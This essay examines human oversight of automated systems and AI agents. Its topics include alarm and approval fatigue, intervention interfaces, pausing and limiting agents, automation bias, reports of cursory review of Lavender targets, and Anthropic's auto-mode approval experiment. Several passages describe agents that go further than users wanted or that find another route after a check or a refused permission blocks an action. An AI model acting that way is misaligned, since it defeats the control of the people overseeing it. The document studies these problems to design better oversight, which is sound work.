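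False alarms make the problem worse. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in a hospital's intensive care units. About 89 per cent of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Responding to every alarm leaves nurses less time for patients, but nurses who learn to ignore alarms may miss a real emergency. Approval fatigue has a similar effect on people who must approve one request after another.

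When harmful steps are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the payment agent takes 10,000 steps a week, 10 of them harmful. A detector that flags 90 per cent of harmful steps and 2 per cent of harmless ones produces about 209 alerts, only 9 of them real. A stricter detector might flag 6 of the harmful steps and only 10 harmless ones, giving the employee 16 alerts.

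The stricter detector misses more, but the employee may still catch more harmful steps with it. Someone who reads all 16 alerts carefully can stop six harmful steps. With the more sensitive detector, they would have to read two-thirds of the 209 alerts just as carefully to expect to stop six. The company should therefore measure how many harmful steps the employee and the detector catch together. The four steps that the stricter detector misses need protection that does not depend on anyone's attention, such as a limit on payment size.

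## What an interface must let people do

An employee who finds a harmful payment among 16 alerts also needs a way to stop it. Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that information alone does not give people meaningful control. Too much of it can tire people until they leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it. The most familiar control is a stop button, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions. It suits emergencies, but most of the problems people notice are too small to justify stopping everything.

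### Why a stop button is not enough

Some lorries have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent serious rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway and cuts in close ahead, the assistant may brake even though the driver has the situation under control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reports that some drivers therefore switch the assistant off where cars join the motorway and occasionally forget to switch it on again. They may later reach a traffic jam with no automatic braking.

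Herrmann suggests a button that interrupts the assistant only for a preset time. The driver doesn't have to remember to turn it back on, because the assistant restarts itself and signals that it has.

People hesitate to use an emergency stop because restarting the system can be slow and expensive. They often let the system run even when something is wrong, or find an unofficial way around the problem. For example, a warehouse worker who can't correct one order without halting the whole system might let the order go through and send the goods back later.

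Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane is not safe, and a surgical robot has to leave its instruments where they do no harm when it stops. If someone stops the payment agent halfway through a batch, it has paid some suppliers but not others, and whoever restarts it may pay some of them twice. Designers therefore have to decide what condition a stop will leave things in, and show that condition to whoever has to deal with it.

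### Changing what a system does for a while

Herrmann's alternative is an "intervention interface", an idea Schmidt and Herrmann introduced in 2017. It lets people change what a system does for a limited time or in a single case. The system stays active in the background during the intervention and resumes its normal work afterward.

Unlike an intervention, a reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine that has a knob for adding more water. If the knob affects only one cup, the next person gets the usual coffee, but if it changes every later cup, that person gets weak coffee without knowing why. If nearly everyone adds water, though, the office should change the standard setting.

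Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention, which apply both to machines that run continuously and to software that decides individual cases.

| Level | What the person does | Example with a running machine | Example with separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system, or rejects a decision for now | Pausing automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delaying an order of goods until a storm is over |
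| 2 | Takes over the detailed work, or changes a decision | Driving by hand past roadworks | Entering special requirements for an emergency |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Lowering a car's speed through beautiful scenery | Removing some goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Makes a temporary change to find out what it does | Raising an alarm threshold to see whether false alarms stop | Avoiding a route to see whether deliveries get faster in rush hour |
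| 5 | Sets a change for a future period or type of case | Reducing a garden's watering for several days | Delaying some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes, with an eye to side effects | Delaying several appliances in a solar-powered home until the sun returns | Holding an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

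A plant operator might move between the levels when software detects pressure fluctuations in a pump and warns that it will soon fail. If she has a spare ready, she could ignore the warning to see whether the pump keeps working (level 1). She could also raise the threshold at which fluctuations trigger a warning (level 3). Before relying on the new threshold, she could check whether the software would still have caught past pump failures (level 4).

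Herrmann orders the levels by mental effort, mainly by how much planning they require. This order helps designers put the simplest actions within immediate reach, but it does not show how much harm an action can do. Pausing a burglar alarm takes almost no thought but leaves the house unprotected, while a thorough experiment with old pump data endangers nobody. An organisation that used the levels to decide who may do what could give its least experienced staff some of the most dangerous controls.

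A timer should return a system to whichever state is safer, which is not always its normal operation. Returning to normal works in the lorry example because the lorry is usually safer with the assistant on. But if an official pauses a program because it is wrongly cutting off people's benefits, and it resumes after 24 hours without anyone having corrected the fault, it will start doing the same harm again.

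Herrmann would allow a system to end an intervention early if the intervention became dangerous. The brake assistant, for example, could switch itself back on when the lorry approached stationary traffic. This would protect an inattentive driver, but it would also override a driver who wanted the assistant to stay off. If designers include such a function, drivers need to know about it before they switch the assistant off.

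### What Herrmann requires of the interface

Herrmann lists seven requirements for an intervention interface:

- Useful information: people can find out whether to intervene, how to do it and what effect it may have, without having to remember the system's earlier settings.
- A clear start and end: everyone affected can tell whether an intervention is under way, and the interface always shows who is responsible for what.
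- Quick access: the controls are as easy to reach and use as an emergency stop.
- Undo: people can end an intervention quickly and reverse its effects, or those of the system's own action, if necessary.
- Records: the system documents interventions and their effects, and employees can add their reasons.
- A choice of options: people can use any of the six levels that suit the work.
- Precise aim: people can correct the system's sensing, its decisions or its actions separately.

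Herrmann explains the last requirement with a car that is parking itself and about to roll over the soil around a tree. The driver could stand in front of the tree so that the car's sensors detect an obstacle. She could also tell the car to turn at a greater distance from obstacles, or press a button each time she wants it to change direction. All three protect the tree, but telling the car to turn earlier is probably the easiest and safest.

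An intervention's start and end must be clear to other people as well as to the person who intervenes. If a homeowner overrides the burglar alarm, the security company has to be able to verify that it was the homeowner and not an intruder. In an office, a colleague on the next shift needs to know that someone has paused a system, and why.

Quick access can conflict with good records. A lorry driver can't type a reason while a car is cutting in, so the system should automatically record the time and place and ask for a comment later, if at all. These records also show when a temporary fix is no longer enough. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, engineers could make the assistant hold back there and warn the driver clearly when it does.

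Chiou and Lee's criteria for a responsive machine support some of these requirements. They include a clear division of tasks and timely notice when the machine lacks what it needs for a task. The criteria are still preliminary. The project team derived them from 15 known problems and plans to test the resulting scale on people.

The evidence for Herrmann's list is also limited. Herrmann acknowledges that the six levels come from analysis, not from observing people at work, and that no empirical study had yet derived such requirements. Designers had built individual functions, such as the "party" button that temporarily changes a heating system's schedule, but no complete intervention interface. Laboratory tests are difficult because people intervene mainly in rare situations that are hard to anticipate or reproduce.

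The brake assistant is a promising place to start, because unwanted braking at motorway entrances happens often enough to study. A haulage company could give half its lorries an ordinary off switch and the other half the timed button, then compare how long the assistant stays off, how often drivers brake hard and how often they press the button. This would test only the simplest level, but forgetting does the most obvious damage there.

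### Different controls for different people

A system with every control on one screen would be hard for most people to use. Liu and Xu propose dividing the controls by role. Everyday users can start and stop a system and accept or reject its output, experts can adjust its settings and rules, and regulators can read its logs and audit its decisions.

In the paper's medical example, a patient can see the diagnosis and ask for a human review. A doctor can add clinical information and "adjust model weights", and a hospital administrator can check the system's accuracy and examine unusual cases.

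Most of this division is sensible, but letting doctors adjust the weights is a mistake if the system is a neural network. The weights are numbers set during training, and a doctor could not predict what changing one would do. The change might also affect other doctors' patients. Doctors need a way to correct a fact, exclude an unreliable measurement or replace the diagnosis for the patient they are treating. Changes to the model should be left to people who can test them.

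Liu and Xu also require that human corrections take effect. If a doctor corrects a diagnosis, the system must use the corrected version. A correction made in one program can easily fail to reach another. For instance, the diagnosis screen might show the doctor's version while the pharmacy's software still has the original, so the pharmacy prepares the wrong drug.

### A panel for a benefits office

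To see how these controls could fit together, suppose a city office pays housing benefit to 20,000 households. Every night, a program compares their claims with employers' payroll records and flags any claim where the income seems too high. Until now, each flag has automatically suspended the payment. Herrmann mentions real benefit-fraud detection systems that had consequences for people before any human could intervene, and warns that such systems may wrongly single out groups such as people with dual citizenship.

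In the new design, a flag has no effect on payment until a caseworker examines the claim. Four people use the panel, and each has different powers.

| | Claimant | Caseworker | Supervisor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | The flag, the facts behind it and the date of the decision | The same facts, all the claimant's documents, and how often this type of flag is wrong | Flags, rejections and confirmed errors, by type of claim and group of claimants | Every past case, with the data and software version used |
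| Can change | Correct a fact or add a document | Reject the flag, wait for more documents or suspend the payment | Pause one type of flag, change a threshold for a set period or stop the program | Nothing in a live case |
| Can reverse | Their own statements; they can also ask a different official to review the decision | Their own decisions, with back payment | Many decisions at once, including letters and debts that followed | Nothing directly, but they can require the office to reopen a case |
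| Can record | An explanation in their own words | A reason for every decision, whether or not it agrees with the flag | A reason for each change, and when to review it | Findings that the office cannot edit |

The claimant's controls let people affected by a decision challenge it, which serves what Davidovic calls democratic legitimacy. They also improve accuracy, because a claimant may be the only person who knows that two jobs seemed to overlap because a former employer reported the last month's wages late. Liu and Xu's patient can ask for a review but can't correct the facts that the reviewer will use.

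The caseworker's controls meet two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access, and allow the informed, conscious decision that Horowitz and Scharre require. Rejecting a flag overrides the program's judgement with the caseworker's own. The panel prompts for a reason even when the caseworker agrees with the flag, so agreeing is not the quicker way to clear a queue. A rejection stays in force until the facts change, because otherwise the program would raise the same flag the next night and the caseworker would have to keep rejecting it or eventually give in.

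The supervisor can limit the program to the cases it handles well, as a moral operational design domain requires. Pausing a type of flag or changing its threshold also helps the office meet the tracking condition when circumstances change. Manheim and Homewood would call these measures control because they prevent failures while the program runs.

The auditor provides what Manheim and Homewood call oversight. The records also link a harmful result back to the people whose decisions led to it, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want. The auditor has no power over live cases, since an auditor who changed them would later have to audit their own work. But the power to reopen a case matters, because a report alone would not help a family that had wrongly lost its benefit.

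Suppose that one night a cleaning company's payroll file arrives twice. The program double-counts the wages of 60 employees and flags all their claims. By noon, three caseworkers have rejected flags, citing double counting, while others have suspended nine payments. The panel groups the three rejections and alerts the supervisor, who pauses all flags based on that company's records. The pause has no timer, because the duplicate file would cause the same errors when the flags resumed.

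The supervisor then tests a correction on the previous month's data to check that removing duplicate entries does not hide real overpayments. The supervisor still has to reverse the nine suspensions, which the panel shows have led to four letters demanding repayment and two notices to landlords. Restoring the money takes one click, but the office has to telephone the landlords, because a tenant could lose their home over a notice that the office has already cancelled in its own database.

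The design doesn't settle whose decision should prevail when people in the office disagree. Chiou and Lee suggest that a machine should put the shared goals of an organisation above the local goals of the person it works with. If the office wants to cut spending, a program built this way might resist a caseworker who rejects many flags. That would take away the caseworker's causal power just when it was needed. It would be better if the program carried out the decision and notified the supervisor, who can reverse it if the caseworker is wrong or dishonest.

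This panel would cost more than a stop button. Caseworkers need time to read documents, and some fraudulent payments will continue while they do. Suppose the office examines 100 flags a month, 40 of them correct, and each examination delays the decision by two weeks, during which the household is paid £200. The office would lose up to £8,000 to the delay, some of which it could recover from later payments. Suspending all 100 payments immediately would withhold £12,000 from 60 households that had done nothing wrong, and repaying them later would not reverse any evictions that resulted.

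### Approving an agent's plan or its steps

Like the staff of the benefits office, people who use an AI agent need to be able to pause it, correct it and undo what it does. They also have to decide when it must ask for permission.

If the agent asks before every step, the user can veto anything but saves little time and soon faces approval fatigue. Approving a plan at the start takes much less effort. However, people easily trust a plan that merely seems plausible, as the earlier experiment with flight bookings and card payments showed.

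A plan gives people more control if software other than the agent enforces it. Suppose the employee who supervises the payment agent approves a plan to pay 12 invoices, totalling at most £9,000, into accounts the company has used before. The banking software can then block a thirteenth payment, or a payment to a new account, until the employee agrees. This limits how much a mistake can cost and alerts the employee when the agent departs from the plan, but it does not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived.

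*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system from Microsoft that requires the user's approval for some actions but not others. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve or refuse it. Scrolling down a page never is, so the agent can do it without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since it could place an order or just show more search results. For these actions, a second language model judges whether the user needs to approve.

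This greatly reduces the number of requests. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions during a task: 200 scrolls, 90 button clicks and 10 file uploads. Approving everything would take 300 decisions. If the user decides only on the 10 uploads and on eight clicks that the second model refers, that falls to 18. But suppose five of the clicks are irreversible and the model refers only four of them. The user can refuse those four but never sees the fifth. Tests of such a system should therefore count the dangerous actions it lets through as well as the interruptions it saves.

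Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to danger. Uploading a public leaflet can't be undone but does no harm. Changing a supplier's account number in a database is easy to undo, but if a payment goes out before anyone notices, the money may be gone. Developers have to classify an action by what it makes possible, which will take a good deal of work in a company that connects its agent to dozens of programs.

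### Pausing an agent and limiting its access

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wants an authorised person to always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). This is one of seven principles for companies that use advanced models. He thinks these companies should assume that any of the models could be compromised, much as they prepare for the possibility that a trusted employee makes a mistake or falls victim to an attacker.

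People will hesitate to stop an agent if doing so destroys hours of work, so the interface should let them pause it instead. A useful pause saves the agent's progress and shows what it has finished, what it has started and what is still waiting. It must also pause any other agents or programs that the agent has started, since they may otherwise keep running. Before the agent resumes, it should check whether anything has changed, since a price or bank balance from before the pause may be out of date.

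Nadella's principle does not specify who should be authorised. If only one manager can pause the agent, that manager may be unavailable when it goes wrong at night. For most office work, an unnecessary pause does little harm, so a company could let any employee pause the agent but only trained staff restart it. That would be a poor rule for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation, where a pause could be as dangerous as a mistake.

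Pausing depends on someone noticing a problem in time, whereas limits on access work continuously. Nadella wants companies to have controls outside the model that limit what it can reach and do. The payment agent might be allowed to read invoices and prepare payments but not to add a bank account or send more than £1,000 without approval. Herrmann's timer can also apply to access. If the agent needs the customer database for one task, its access can expire after an hour, even if everyone forgets to revoke it.

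Rules about how a model should behave are different from limits imposed on it from outside. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist Code of Conduct" for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding aim is for humans to retain meaningful control over AI, and that it forbids models from trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and to use it to guide its models from 2027.

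Training a model to cooperate with its users and limiting its access complement each other. A cooperative model might warn users before making a risky change that no engineer had thought to block. But training may not produce the intended behaviour, so a company should not have to rely on it alone to make a model stop. An access limit still works if training fails, provided the agent can't change the limit itself.

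Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a human-readable, tamper-proof record, and he wants audits that do not depend on the model under review. The records help people assign blame for an agent's actions and reverse them, since reversing them requires a complete and accurate list of what the agent did.

### Undo, and what to do without it

Undo is simple when an agent edits a document, because the computer can keep the previous version. It is harder when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent gives a supplier a new reference number and then copies that number into 40 invoices. Reversing only the first change would leave the invoices with a number that no longer matches any supplier in the database. The interface should show these connections and offer to reverse the whole group of changes, or to restore everything to its state before the agent began.

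Restoring everything can erase work that people have done on the same files in the meantime. An employee who returns the database to its state at nine o'clock, for example, might delete what colleagues entered at ten. The agent could avoid much of this loss by working on a copy, so that a person can compare it with the original and accept the changes they want.

Some actions cannot be undone. A company can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may refuse. It can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the reader has still seen the first message. If an interface offers an "undo" button for such actions, people may approve them less carefully because they expect to be able to reverse them. The button should be labeled with what it does, such as "request a refund".

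Delaying an action that can't be undone can give people a chance to cancel it. The right length of delay depends on how soon people usually notice mistakes. Suppose a company made 20 mistaken payments last year, and employees noticed 4 within ten minutes, another 11 within a day and the other 5 after more than a week. A ten-minute hold would have let the company cancel 4 of the payments. A one-day hold would have let it cancel 15, and few suppliers would object to waiting that long.

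Waiting longer to catch the other five would probably annoy suppliers, so the company needs a different method for large payments to new accounts. An employee could call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, not the one on the invoice, and a second employee could approve the payment. The agent could also send £1 first and wait for the supplier to confirm that it had arrived. This would catch a mistyped account number but not fraud, because a fraudster would also confirm the payment.

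Delays and tests are not enough for a few actions. Once an agent has published patients' medical records, deleting the page will not remove the copies readers have saved or make them forget what they read. A person should approve each such action individually with the exact content in view, and if nobody has time to read it, the agent should not have permission to publish.

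## How control is lost in the person

An interface can show a person the exact content of an action, but it can't make them read it. Someone with good information and a working button may have stopped paying attention, may no longer have the skill to judge what they see, or may have only seconds for each decision. Engineers knew about lapses in attention and loss of skill decades before anyone built an AI agent.

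### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to operators when computers take over the running of industrial plants. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state.
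3. People acquire and keep all of these by running the process themselves.
4. Once the machine runs the process, they rarely do so.
5. Operators are therefore least prepared at the moment they have to take over.

Experienced operators may lose their skill after a long period of only watching a process. A skilled operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots and then has to correct the correction. Operators who are out of practice may also not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy response. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so the job needs more skill than normal. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

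Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision may not be good enough to check it.

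Bainbridge still recommends that a plant shut down automatically where it can do so cheaply and safely, so that nobody needs the skill to rescue it. Her argument is strongest for systems such as aircraft in flight, which have to keep going while a person works out what is wrong. It also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

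Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents are harder to supervise than Bainbridge's plants in one respect, because people can use them for almost anything. Nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, so supervisors can't practise handling every failure.

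### Falling out of the loop

People can lose track of a situation long before they lose any skill. In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge, and then made the program fail. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control participants had kept strongly affected their awareness, and the researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had stopped working things out and were only receiving information.

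If so, leaving people part of the work should help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control for this reason. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift. A company that uses an AI agent could similarly have its programmers write some of the code themselves, though that work would be slower.

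### Whether people lose the skill

Bainbridge worried that experienced operators would get worse at work they no longer did, and that later generations would never learn it properly. Most of the recent evidence on AI concerns people who are still learning.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Of these, 191 chosen at random had an AI assistant for some of the problems and could type "answer?" to get a solution. When they later worked alone, they did worse and were less persistent than the people who had never had help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result in programming, where people with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. Someone who has not learned the library is poorly equipped to judge whether an agent is using it safely.

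An employer might not notice the loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who used AI scored higher with help than they did afterwards without it. A manager who sees only the assisted work could overestimate how well an employee would cope if the system failed.

The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help them. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent after it. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and neither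 the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The study gives reason to suspect that AI caused the decline but does not show that it did.

The evidence is therefore stronger for learners than for experts, and even for learners it mostly covers short periods. *Epistemic Transfer* warns that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The way people use AI also matters. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made learners think about when to rely on an AI assistant limited the harm. Their later unaided results were close to those of people who had no AI, but not better.

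### Automation bias

People who keep their skills may still not use them. Automation bias can lead them to overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it, or to follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI. This supports the design of the benefits-office panel, which asked caseworkers for a reason whether or not they agreed with the program.

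The strength of automation bias varies across studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Of the other nine, five used online workers who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects.

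This is encouraging for a doctor with one difficult patient and time to think, but less so for a professional who must clear 200 cases in a morning and has much the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

### Too many cases, too little time

In a hypothetical office, software flags 2,000 cases a day for ten reviewers who each work eight hours. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per case, if nobody takes a break or asks a colleague for advice. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can properly check only 800 cases. If the software is wrong in 20 of the 2,000 cases, a random 800 would include about eight of those errors. The office would need 25 reviewers to check every case properly.

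AI agents make this worse because they can produce work faster than people can read it, and a company can run many at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Reviewers start to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex and may eventually stop engaging with the work. The organisation may not notice for a long time, because review can become ineffective well before a serious error gets through.

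The most serious allegation of cursory human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source reported personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, added that officers knew Lavender misidentified people in about 10 per cent of cases.

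At 20 seconds a case, the ten reviewers in the invented office would finish their 2,000 cases in 67 minutes. But what they check matters even more than how long they take. Knowing a person's sex is almost no help in judging whether they belong to an armed group. If 100 of 1,000 men on a list were there by mistake, checking that each was male would find none of the errors.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the same day that it used AI to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). In a longer statement that June, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. Under the procedures the statement describes, an analyst must identify each target without relying on the database alone, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander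 must assess the particular attack.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender differently, as a machine-learning system that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, with officers setting the score at which someone becomes a target. This description draws on press reports and on a presentation in which an Israeli officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when or where the army used it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

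The IDF's statement mainly describes what its rules require, so it does not establish what officers did under pressure. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and in the original passage only one of them gives the 20-second figure. If the IDF is right, a 20-second check could be the last of several and need not be careless. If the sources are right, it was often the only human check, and the officers were in much the same position as Asaro's operator, who authorises attacks from a list streaming across a screen.

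### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code, has published a large experiment on people who approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

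To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

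The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, which automatically checks an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table is calculated from that by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
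| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so some of this fall could reflect differences between the people tested, unless the timing of the commands was random.

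The test setting may have made people look worse than they are. The testers had no project of their own to lose, like the online workers in the studies of automation bias. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have encouraged them to be careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier, undated post, gives error rates for a previous version of the check. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The sample of 52 is small, but these cases are closer to everyday work than an obviously dangerous command is. Anthropic wrote that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure,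 and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who really did review every action carefully.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and an agent that interrupts less is more useful to customers. Its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users were not assigned to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

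The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user couldn't make an informed decision.

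Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They clearly read some of what it shows them. But a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure does not show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

### Rules that require oversight people cannot give

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that rules requiring human review have two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the checking that the rules expect of them. The rules also make it seem acceptable for governments to use flawed systems without fixing them, because they assume that people can do this checking.

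This could leave people worse off. In an invented example, a benefits agency considers a program that gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. Officials would not let it run unsupervised, but they approve it because a caseworker will review every decision. The caseworkers catch 15 of the 100 errors, and the other 85 people are harmed by a program the agency would have rejected if it had known how little the review would achieve. When the errors come to light, the agency can also blame the caseworkers, who become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

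This conclusion depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. If its staff used to get 120 decisions in 1,000 wrong by themselves, the program is an improvement even with poor review. If the agency would have bought the program even without a rule on oversight, the caseworkers prevent 15 errors. The studies of experts also suggest that some people check much better than others.

Green's remedy deals with most of these objections. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, rather than rely mainly on individual reviewers. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. The benefits agency could run the program on old cases with known answers and have caseworkers review the results. If they caught only 15 of every 100 errors, the agency could decide whether to improve the program, change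 the review or abandon both.

### Ways to make review work

An organisation can ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. A programmer who approves a plan and then a few irreversible steps has more time for each decision and understands better why it matters. People can also address the purpose of an action more easily in a plan than in a prompt about one command. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permissions and watched the agent carry on with another approach, unsure whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. That person may have objected to the purpose of the action.

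People may move towards this way of working anyway as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. They may have learned where to look, though interrupting more often does not prove that they interrupted at the right moments.

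Training helps most with faults that people can foresee. Bainbridge recommended practice on simulators but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge added that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching supervisors to recognise their own fatigue and rotating them before their attention fails. Rotation is easier to enforce than alertness because a manager can see whether someone has taken a break.

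An office can also keep reviewers alert by adding test cases with known errors. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The office can reduce this problem by telling reviewers that a case was a test as soon as they have decided it. Suppose the office with 2,000 cases and 20 real errors a day adds 40 tests. Errors then make up 2.9 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent, so reviewers have more reason to look for them. If they catch 30 of the 40, the office can estimate that they miss about five real errors a day, as long as the tests resemble real errors. At 2.4 minutes each, the tests take 96 minutes. Unless the office provides this extra time, reviewers will check all cases faster.

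Automated review avoids fatigue, and Anthropic's evidence suggests it catches far more of the obviously dangerous commands than tired people do. But it raises Bainbridge's question about the alarm again, since somebody has to find out when the check itself is wrong. Test cases could help detect those errors too. Leaving careless human approvals in place meanwhile also carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of the data developers use to train later systems.

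### Whether an automated check preserves human control

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a three-hour task. An automated check blocks two of the agent's actions, but each time it finds another way to proceed, and the programmer sees only the finished work. The main definitions of meaningful human control disagree about whether the programmer was in control.

| Definition | How it applies to the programmer | Human control |
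|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | The programmer made a conscious decision to start the agent, and needed to know what it could do and what the check might miss. | Preserved, given that knowledge and proper training |
| Roff and Moyes | A person started the task and is accountable, and another system may intervene. For weapons, a person must judge every attack. | Preserved here, but replaced for weapons |
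| Boardman and Butcher | The programmer could choose the task, but had no informed choice about the individual actions. | Partly replaced |
| Sterz and colleagues | The programmer did not know about any particular danger in time to avert it. | Replaced, even if harm becomes rarer |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The system tracks the programmer's reasons better if the check stops what they would not want. Somebody must still understand its limits and accept responsibility. | Preserved, and perhaps strengthened |
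| Robbins | The company that designed the check decided which actions counted as dangerous. | Moved to other people |
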